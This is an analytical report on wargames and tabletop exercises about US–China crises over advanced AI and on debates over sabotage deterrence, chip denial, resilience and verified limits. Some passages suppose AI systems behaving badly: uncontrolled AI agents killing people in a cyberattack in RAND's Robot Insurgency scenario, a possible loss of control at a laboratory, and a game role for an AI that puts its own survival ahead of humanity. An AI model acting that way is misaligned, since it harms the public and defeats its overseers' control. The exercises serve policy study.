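# De-escalation and escalation moves in simulated great-power AI crises

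## The exercises and how they are run

Simulated AI crises are role-played confrontations over advanced artificial intelligence. Players act as presidents, ministers and company executives, and decide what their government or firm does next in a crisis presented by the organizers. The crisis usually sets the United States against China in a competition for a lead in AI or for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried out an early version in July 2017. Since then think tanks, a Canadian government office and local volunteer groups have run their own exercises, with players ranging from students to members of Congress. Much of the interest is in whether particular moves, such as a call to the other leader, an embargo on chips or an act of sabotage, calm a crisis or worsen it.

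People use games to study great-power AI crises because they have no past ones to consult. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is an after-action report, the organizers' written account of what players did and said, from the US research organization RAND. Smith and colleagues argue that games suit problems in which nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they connect. They also expect American policy on AGI to take shape mainly through responses to incidents, which is a reason to rehearse those responses.

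The technology at stake differs between exercises. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions of AGI require human-level performance at every intellectual task, while others emphasize rapid progress beyond human level. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams race toward "radically transformative AI", an advance on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A government might go to war over a second industrial revolution but not over software that does office work well, so results from one game may not apply to another.

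### How a turn runs and who decides the outcome

In a tabletop exercise, players take official roles and discuss how to respond to a scenario, usually over two or more turns. A crisis game adds rival teams that make moves against each other, and an umpire or a set of rules decides the results. The labels overlap. The designers of Intelligence Rising call it a tabletop exercise, but it is also a crisis game because it has rival teams and an umpire.

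Gruetzemacher and colleagues place the tabletop exercise between the decision game and the full-scale wargame. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a short prompt, and their answers usually don't change the story. A full-scale wargame lasts days, sometimes more than a week, and can take over a year to plan. Analysts were running games about nuclear catastrophe by the 1960s, and the Cold War crisis games gave players many of the same moves as the AI exercises.

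A typical turn begins with a briefing on the state of the world. The players ask questions, confer and choose their actions. Somebody then rules on the results, the clock moves ahead by a week or by several months, and the next turn starts from the new situation. If the American team orders a cyberattack on a Chinese data center, for example, in the simplest arrangement the facilitator running the session decides whether it worked. Some facilitators roll dice when the result could go either way. In matrix games, the ruling takes into account the resources each side has committed. Larger games may have a white cell, a person or group whose only role is to make these rulings.

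Other exercises follow a script. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players first advise the president on a cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. This happens regardless of what they advised in the first turn, so their advice cannot make the crisis better or worse.

All of this limits what an exercise can prove about a move. A team's decision to call Beijing shows how the people on that team behaved. The evidence that the call calmed the crisis is weaker, because the other players, the facilitator, the dice or the scriptwriter determined what happened next.

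How far a result can be trusted also depends on how organizers record the game. The most reliable record is a count of how many teams, out of the total, made the call. A coded result takes more judgment because analysts sort players' actions into categories under fixed rules, but a second analyst can repeat the sorting to check it. A facilitator's impression, such as "teams often call", may be right, but nobody else can check it.

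### The moves, from a phone call to nuclear use

An escalation ladder is an ordering of hostile moves from mild to extreme, and each step on it is a rung. Two of the moves that players make in AI crises belong on the ground beneath the ladder, because governments make them to calm a rival. One is a direct call between leaders. The other is an offer of inspections or of a compute cap. Compute means the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems, and a compute cap is an agreed limit on how much of it a state or company may use. Such an agreement needs verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps it. Above the ground, the rungs run roughly as follows:

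1. Announce a breakthrough in AI, or hide one.
2. Cut off the rival's supply of chips, or impose sanctions.
3. Sabotage the rival's AI projects by cyberattack.
4. Blockade or invade Taiwan, a center of chip production, or send forces to defend it.
5. Strike data centers or chip plants with missiles or bombs.
6. Threaten to use nuclear weapons.
7. Use one.

The nuclear threshold, the line between conventional war and any use of a nuclear weapon, lies between the last two rungs. The order of the lower rungs is open to dispute. An embargo on chips may harm a country more than a small cyberattack, and one rival may see an announcement as candor while another sees it as a boast. Governments can also misjudge which rung they are on. Sabotage is often secret, and a response to it depends on attribution, or establishing who carried it out. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs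 of Robot Insurgency discussed who was behind the cyberattack. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and would require them to forestall Beijing around Taiwan, whereas an attack by a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with Beijing. They thought it very hard to do both.

Four ideas help explain why a player picks one move over another. The first is deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening harmful consequences. For example, Washington might warn Beijing that it will sabotage any crash program to build AGI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, cites a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to base a lasting arrangement on such threats. Under this arrangement, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

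Reassurance means convincing a rival that it will not be harmed if it holds back. A United States on the verge of AGI might promise to leave China's government and nuclear forces alone, and offer Beijing a way to verify this. Threats and reassurance depend on each other, since a rival that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to give in to a threat.

An off-ramp is a way for a party to stop escalating without accepting defeat. For example, if Chinese ships have surrounded Taiwan in what Beijing calls an exercise, Beijing can declare the exercise complete and send the ships home.

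A signal is an act meant to show a rival one's intentions or abilities. A speech about peaceful aims is a signal, but a government planning to attack could give the same speech. Shutting down a large training run in front of foreign inspectors is a costly signal, which a bluffing government would not send.

### AI as the stake and AI as a tool

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario is a crisis about AI itself, unlike scenarios in which AI is only one element. China announces a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports what emerged from RAND's six runs of the scenario.

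*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports on a July 2026 exercise about a crisis over Taiwan in which AI is a tool. Members of two House committees played the US side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The crisis opens in summer 2027, with the Chinese military effectively quarantining the island while American intelligence detects preparations for a cyberattack.

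The difference affects players' moves because delay has different consequences in the two crises. If both sides pause over Taiwan, the status quo holds. But a government that believes in a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain for whoever reaches AGI first, may see each month of talks as a month of falling behind. That belief is also the usual motive for a preventive attack, one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A player who negotiates patiently over Taiwan might therefore act quite differently in a race for AGI.

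Several exercises with AGI in their titles fit neither description, because the danger comes from somewhere other than the rival power. Washington and Beijing could well want the same thing in such a crisis. The attackers in Robot Insurgency are AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used RAND's format. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members whose main adversaries were criminals exploiting an AI model.

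### Games in which someone plays Beijing

Intelligence Rising has the longest record of the games with live opponents. Its basic form has four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among lines of AI development that the designers laid out in advance. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. A team may keep its actions or research secret by having the facilitator resolve them privately, which lets a company hide a breakthrough or a state hide an attack.

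The facilitator tracks each team's soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Policy actions draw on these resources and change them. With only two actions a turn, a president who uses one for talks with Beijing has one left for everything else. From 2020, the designers added victory conditions for each team and conditions under which all the teams lose together. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes four- to five-hour sessions of the board-game version, played with cards and dice.

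Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. All used the rules of the online version, though some groups played in one room. Five games, with 20 to 60 participants each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The rest had between 4 and 20 participants, most often 8 to 12. The hosts included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, and at least 39 games had some players who worked on AI or its governance or were training to. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China; eight were fully remote. Every game had someone playing the Chinese government, but that player seldom had close knowledge of it. The facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party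 to playing a president of the other.

The findings are facilitators' impressions. After each game, the facilitator could fill in a form that described the play and ranked the presence of eleven themes, such as agreements between states and military threats. Forms exist for 17 of the 43 games. The three senior facilitators reread their own forms and separately listed their answers to three research questions. They then sorted the answers into clusters together, in a session led by a colleague who had run none of the games. All three had helped design the game and had shared lessons for years, so their accounts are not independent. They write that races "often" split the teams into national blocs, with the loser using military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Axios's retelling says that governments that fall behind "sometimes" resort to force. The facilitators' summaries give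 no frequencies, so readers can't tell which word is more accurate.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes the forecast *AI 2027*, built a looser game. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a session announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes three to four hours of play, in turns that last about 30 minutes and cover one to three months of the story each. The story starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as its best engineers. Players take the roles of the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the result is uncertain.

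Dice can also determine the AI's goals. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls playing the AI in a session of about a dozen people. A bad roll gave him a character that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. An AI with its own goals is an actor that the Washington–Beijing escalation ladder doesn't account for, and a quarrel between the two governments may serve those goals.

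*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and the session Adler attended used that forecast's pace of AI progress. Because the exercises and the forecast have influenced each other, agreement between them is weak evidence for either. Most of the evidence about the moves made in these exercises comes from accounts by players and organizers.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy think tank, held a single exercise in Washington on April 8, 2025, at a Johns Hopkins symposium. The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control over an AI at a leading laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and finally the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Participants played China and US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) summarizes the questions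 they considered, including how to verify intelligence and respond proportionately, but does not give the number of players or list their moves.

### Exercises in which only Washington is in the room

RAND's "Day After AGI" series is by far the largest set of exercises. Girven, writing for RAND's AGI project in late 2025, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 700 seats, or 13 to 14 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, a more recent overview, puts the total in the hundreds. Only some of these runs concern rivalry with China, and among those, AGI is most clearly what is at stake in the six runs of Two Moonshots.

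Each exercise has 10 to 16 players, who are not asked to prepare. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In each of the two turns, an expert briefs the committee, the members discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and they recommend a path to the president. At the end they look back at their first response. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later search the notes for the judgments that shaped the discussion and for the capabilities and plans that players wished they had.

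This evidence is more systematic than an impression but less so than a coded result. The analysts work from written notes and often say whether a point came up in every run or only in two. But they set out to find gaps in American preparedness, and they do not tally moves. The staff papers also matter, since a committee may favor sanctions partly because the papers listed them as an option.

Nobody plays the Chinese government, so if the committee recommends offering inspections, no one accepts or rejects the offer or suspects a trick. The exercises therefore show which moves a group of Americans tends to favor, but not how a rival would respond. The players are not always officials. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts. In one run, all 11 players had served in government; in another, 11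 of 12 were analysts, nine of them junior.

The exercise in Ottawa on March 26, 2025 was further still from a crisis game. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in breakout groups discussing five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to superintelligence that nobody controls. The scenario closest to a great-power race, "hypercompetition", has two or more controllable superintelligences existing at once. The participants weighed risks and policies but did not play opposing sides, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota can report what the participants recommended but not how any move turned out.

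| Exercise | Runs | Players | Opposing team | Form of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 (2020–2024) | Usually 8–12 | Yes | Impressions of three facilitators; forms for 17 games |
| RAND "Day After AGI" | 52 by late 2025, more since | 10–16 | No | Analysts' reading of notes; some counts by run |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before *AI 2027*, others since | About 12 in one session | Yes, plus an AI player | Accounts by players and organizers |
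| IST | 1 (2025) | No figure given | Yes, a China role | Organizers' short summary |
| CIGI and Privy Council Office | 1 (2025) | About 30 | No | Organizers' report on the discussion |

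## The case for threats and denial

Some strategists believe that pressure keeps the peace in a race for advanced AI, and they recommend two kinds. One is a threat to wreck the project of any state that tries to win outright. The other is denial, which means keeping a rival so short of chips and so far behind that it never comes close to winning.

### Why a rival would not sit still

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), makes the full case for MAIM, the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and so more capable than AGI.

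The argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) imagine a government with superhuman AI scientists and engineers. It might develop missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons that nobody else could match, and perhaps escape nuclear deterrence altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja think its greatest advantage would be the speed at which it could produce one breakthrough after another. States have often lived with a rival's superiority in some class of weapon, but in their view no state could safely live with a rival that had this advantage.

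Hendrycks and colleagues argue that promises of good behavior would not help much. Russia, they write, would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes only. Even a rival that believed this would have reason to worry, because the leading state might lose control of its AI. In their view, the leading state therefore threatens other states' survival whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it.

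All this assumes that somebody can pull far ahead. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow very quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They add that most leading AI companies are planning for one.

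The last step in the argument is that rivals can intervene. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are too large, and give off too much heat, to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the AI race.

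A state that understands all this won't make a bid for dominance, because it will expect sabotage if it does. The logic applies to either side. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that accompanied the paper, says that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers if Beijing were about to reach superintelligence first, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would probably do much the same if Washington were about to get there. It recommends that the United States state the threat openly, and expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rival projects to make the threat credible.

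### From espionage to strikes on data centers

The ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe begins with espionage, since a state has to know what its rival is building before it can disrupt it. Covert sabotage comes next. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished AI performs poorly. If that isn't enough, the state can move to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. The next steps are physical strikes on data centers and then wider conflict between the two countries. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary.

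Delaney's review of the debate over deterrence and artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, extends the ladder by asking what China might do to the United States if the US were racing ahead. He puts repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers just below missile strikes. The top two rungs are tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and, above them, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continental United States. Delaney considers the higher rungs far less likely than the lower ones.

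A threat to attack a nuclear-armed rival could start a war, so a large part of the proposal is about controlling escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues want the two sides to make the steps of escalation clear to each other in advance. If Beijing knows that Washington regards the sabotage of a training run as a warning about AI, it is less likely to mistake the sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want governments to place data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.

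Each side must also be able to see what the other is doing. Espionage reveals some of it. Hendrycks and Khoja would add agreed verification measures, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Without them, a government might misread the evidence and attack a harmless project, or overlook a dangerous one.

MAIM also requires the projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja urge states not to harden their AI development in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. According to Delaney, a government that preferred MAIM to a race would therefore stop short of the highest grade of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see into its projects and disable them by cyberattack, and would have less reason to use missiles.

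Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could move to one that relied more on verification. They think the threat makes that transition possible, because a wary government won't agree to halt its own development unless it can detect and stop a violation by the other side.

### Replies to the critics

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work, such as reliable retaliation and clear attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation because a state acts before its rival has finished building, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear program. They add that attribution matters less too, since sabotage stops a project even if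 the victim never learns who did it.

Other critics have focused on the red line, the point at which a project would provoke sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, treats a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to impose consequences on whoever crosses it as conditions of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the red line. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that if it proved too fast, states could use the same verification measures to enforce an earlier limit.

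Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede, however, that a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI" would be too vague to shape a rival's expectations. The concession matters for exercises such as RAND's Two Moonshots, in which China announces that it will build AGI.

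*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM could become unstable unless states find better ways to observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they attribute these dangers to the race for superintelligence itself, and say they would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

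Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise the most fundamental objection to the logic of the threat. A state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or carries on and has it sabotaged, but carrying on gives it some chance of succeeding first. If the program is all it stands to lose, the threat gives a determined state no reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carried on would face more than sabotage. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less money for research, and would risk worse attacks as its rivals escalated. If rivals reserved their most severe threats for the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the state might choose safer ones. If it hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what kind of opponent they faced. Rehman and colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive".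 Hendrycks and Khoja say that this description fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defense. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr has since proposed mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative.

### Keeping the rival behind

Advocates of denial want to prevent China from catching up with the United States. They write more about who will set the rules for AI than about how crises begin. But their position implies that a government years away from superintelligence cannot make a bid for dominance, so Washington would never have to decide whether to sabotage one.

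A policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, sets out two scenarios for 2028 and argues that democracies must lead in AI. It describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models. Democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which the paper credits to their own innovation and to US export controls on advanced chips sold to China. The paper argues that Washington's main task is to avoid giving that lead away. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cites a forecast that the total compute capacity of Huawei, Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor, will be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

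Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic, which competes with them, attributes this to smuggled chips, access to American compute through data centers in other countries, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. It proposes closing these loopholes. Tarun Chhabra, who leads the company's work on national security policy, testified before the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough to extend America's lead, and urged senators to remember above all the importance of access to advanced chips (Chhabra, 2025).

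Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for chip controls since at least early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost. He thought DeepSeek's success made the controls more important, although some observers concluded that they had failed. He added that American companies would still have to build better models. He also gave a reason to seek a lead, which is that AI can help to build smarter AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Hendrycks and Khoja cite this remark as a reason for rivals to fear whoever gets ahead.

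His more recent position combines denial with slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He still wants democracies' lead over autocracies to be "as large as possible" (quoted in CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*), because the lead gives them room to slow down. If China were two years behind, for example, an American company could spend six months on safety tests and remain well ahead, but it could not do so if the gap were two months.

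Others put speed first. CBS News reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China, and that President Trump said whoever wins AI wins. Yet Trump is less strict than Amodei about denying China AI technology. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China others, such as Nvidia's H200. Amodei would stop sales of advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and act against unauthorized distillation.

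The two kinds of pressure overlap, since Hendrycks and colleagues also favor chip controls and a stronger American chip industry. But they disagree with Amodei about how large a lead is safe. He wants the largest lead possible, while they warn against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because they expect rivals to act before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war once it had lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its best models.

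### Claims that an exercise could test

Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three claims: China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it therefore sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. He personally estimates the probability of the first claim at about 70 percent and of each of the others at about 60 percent, assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more.

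Before any of this can happen, China has to notice what the United States is doing. Games with live opponents could help test whether rivals notice each other's projects in time. For example, teams in Intelligence Rising can keep their research secret, so an organizer could count how often the other side found out and how often it guessed wrong. These counts would depend partly on how easy the rules made spying.

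Games are a poor way to learn how long sabotage would delay a project, because a facilitator or a dice roll usually determines how much damage an attack does. They are better suited to studying retaliation, which depends on what people choose to do. A team that has lost a data center can negotiate, sabotage the attacker's projects in return, or escalate beyond sabotage. MAIM works as intended only if teams mostly avoid that escalation.

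The case for denial depends on whether the leader can stay ahead without provoking an attack. NDTV notes that Beijing could respond to further pressure by restricting the rare earths that American missile and drone makers need, and a Chinese team might also consider sabotage or a move against Taiwan. An exercise can test this only if players on the trailing side are free to choose any of these responses, and RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises have no such players.

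## The case for restraint, reassurance and verified limits

Other strategists think threats could start the war they are meant to prevent. These strategists would rather give the government that is losing the race a reason to wait.

Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that a government considering a preventive attack compares it with leaving things as they are. A threat makes attacking look worse without making waiting look better. If leaders expect ruin from waiting, they may attack even when their chances are poor, as Japan did in 1941. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel much the same.

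People who accept this logic disagree about how to make waiting more attractive. Analysts at RAND would make AI projects so resilient that an attack achieves little, which a government can do without anyone else's consent. Others favor a slowdown, which depends on inspection. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising want the winner to promise in advance that it will leave other states to govern themselves, which works only if those states believe the promise.

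### Making an attack a bad bargain

Mazarr doubts that anyone will suddenly pull far ahead. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with discoveries taking years to turn into products or weapons. If so, no state would gain complete power over the rest in a single moment. He adds that most reports on official thinking in Beijing describe a similar view, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

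If AI progress is gradual, a government deciding when to sabotage its rival has no clear threshold to watch for. Mazarr fears that both sides would study each other's AI work with near-paranoia and be ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. He also doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible, because each country has hundreds of AI-related targets and neither could hit them all without nuclear weapons.

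Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Washington and Beijing would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and might work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for pledges to solve the problem, so he relies most on resilience, which means hiding, dispersing and defending the AI industry and preparing the rest of society to withstand cyberattacks and other disruption.

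Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is modeled on Cold War deterrence, which rested on each superpower's ability to retaliate. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts this logic by making first strikes a normal part of the system.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea into a strategy for the United States. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack meant absorbing it and still being able to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter a rival's fast-improving AI-enabled forces. They intend Rideout to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterward. They do not intend it to win the race or slow it down.

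Dispersal lowers the payoff of a first strike. If a company trains its best model in one enormous data center, a successful attack might set it back a year, and a frightened rival might accept some risk of war to achieve that. If the company spreads the work over ten sites, keeps spare capacity in allied countries and can rebuild quickly, the same attack might set it back only a few weeks. The attacker would run the same risk of war for a much smaller gain. Mueller also lists concealment, active defenses and the hardening of individual targets. These measures are in place before a crisis begins, so they don't depend on whether a rival believes Washington will keep its word.

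Protective measures are also expensive. Governments and companies pay most of the cost up front, and duplicated sites and tighter security slow down the research they protect. Attackers can still look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller notes that protection deters an attack only if the attacker stands to lose something by trying. A cyberattack may take so few resources that a government loses little by attempting one that will probably fail. Better attribution would help, because an attacker that expects to be identified must also expect retaliation.

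Data centers have already been attacked in a conflict that began for other reasons. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, in response to the military operation Epic Fury.

Supporters of MAIM want projects to stay vulnerable, so they object that resilience removes a danger that should remain. A government that planned to race to superintelligence undisturbed would also harden its projects. A well-protected American project would frighten Beijing as much as an exposed one and leave Beijing fewer ways to stop it short of war. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot maximize both protection and the vulnerability that might reassure a rival. But he points out that most protective measures, unlike tanks or missiles, add little to a state's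 power to attack.

That gives a rival some reassurance, but the rival worries most about what the AI inside the data center will be able to do. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable against well-prepared nuclear forces. Even perfect missile defenses, he writes, could not stop a state from smuggling in bombs or releasing underwater drones near a port. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that comes second in the race is still very hard to conquer and has less reason to gamble on war.

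*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, makes the opposing argument that nuclear weapons only buy time. It argues that a state has to use that time to make its deterrent more secure, and that without a comparable AI base it will do so too slowly and eventually lose its power. Mazarr's advice to keep up answers this argument for the United States, but not for a country that tries to keep up and can't.

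Losing the race to AGI may matter less if a country's success depends on other things. In July 2026, RAND described the competition as five races, including one to adopt AI throughout the economy and one to manage its risks. A country that handled accidents and misuse well could come out ahead of the one that reached AGI first. Few governments are likely to hold back because of this argument unless they already doubt that the winner takes everything.

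### Slowing down under inspection

A verified slowdown addresses the fear more directly, because neither side would be close to the breakthrough that the other dreads. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a LessWrong post, proposes that states develop AI in a shared program under multilateral oversight, starting with achievable milestones and strengthening them over time. During disputes, the proposal would use transparent mechanisms to slow or pause development and keep a quarrel from becoming a nuclear crisis. The program should be open and rewarding enough that no rational government would prefer to work alone in secret.

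A government could also start with its own AI companies. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes a "pacing" plan in which the United States would decide in advance how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

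IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends closing gaps in chip controls and keeping open the option of international cooperation on the same risks, so support for denial today doesn't rule out support for an agreement later.

Fear of a shared disaster could lead rivals to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the AI race using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. He then adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The intuition is that winning is worth less if each step toward it raises the chance of a catastrophe that also harms the winner.

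Inspection is the harder part. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can observe nuclear facilities, and nuclear technology has fairly narrow uses. But the same AI system may serve a bank and an air force, so an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating also sees military and economic secrets.

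Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This might calm fears about weapons, but it would not limit the civilian research that leads to AGI. A cap on computing power comes closer to limiting that research. Inspectors could count chips without learning what each one is computing, though they might miss software improvements that get more out of the permitted chips.

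Critics of a slowdown disagree about what makes a race dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals have, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. A slowdown would prolong that period, although good inspections would reduce the uncertainty. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that speed makes a race more dangerous, because fierce competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security.

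The case for denial raises a more troubling objection to a cap. Like Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner wants democracies to lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the risks are greatest in a tight race, when each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get there first. If the United States and China agreed to a cap and reached it together, and the agreement then collapsed, they would start level in the kind of race he fears most. Hendrycks and Khoja would keep the threat of sabotage in reserve for that moment, so they object to a cap without a threat behind it.

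### Promising the loser its autonomy

The third proposal came out of Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators grew more worried about war as they watched trailing blocs attack the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute these attacks to the runner-up's fear for its existence. Without a treaty on what would happen to other states afterward, the runner-up could see the leader's success as the end of its system of government and feel justified in attacking. Even strong efforts to make the AI safe often failed to prevent attacks, because the runner-up feared permanent domination by a rival with different values.

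The facilitators concluded that states need to guarantee each other's autonomy before anyone wins the AI race. In their example, China wins but has already agreed to let Western states build their own advanced AI, perhaps with some restrictions. Although the facilitators live in Britain and the United States and are committed to Western values, they have grown more willing to accept a Chinese victory on such terms, since losing the race would be far better than a global catastrophe.

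They call such agreements "often a necessary condition" for the best outcomes. This is an impression from 43 games, and they do not report how many of those games included a guarantee or how often the runner-up attacked with and without one.

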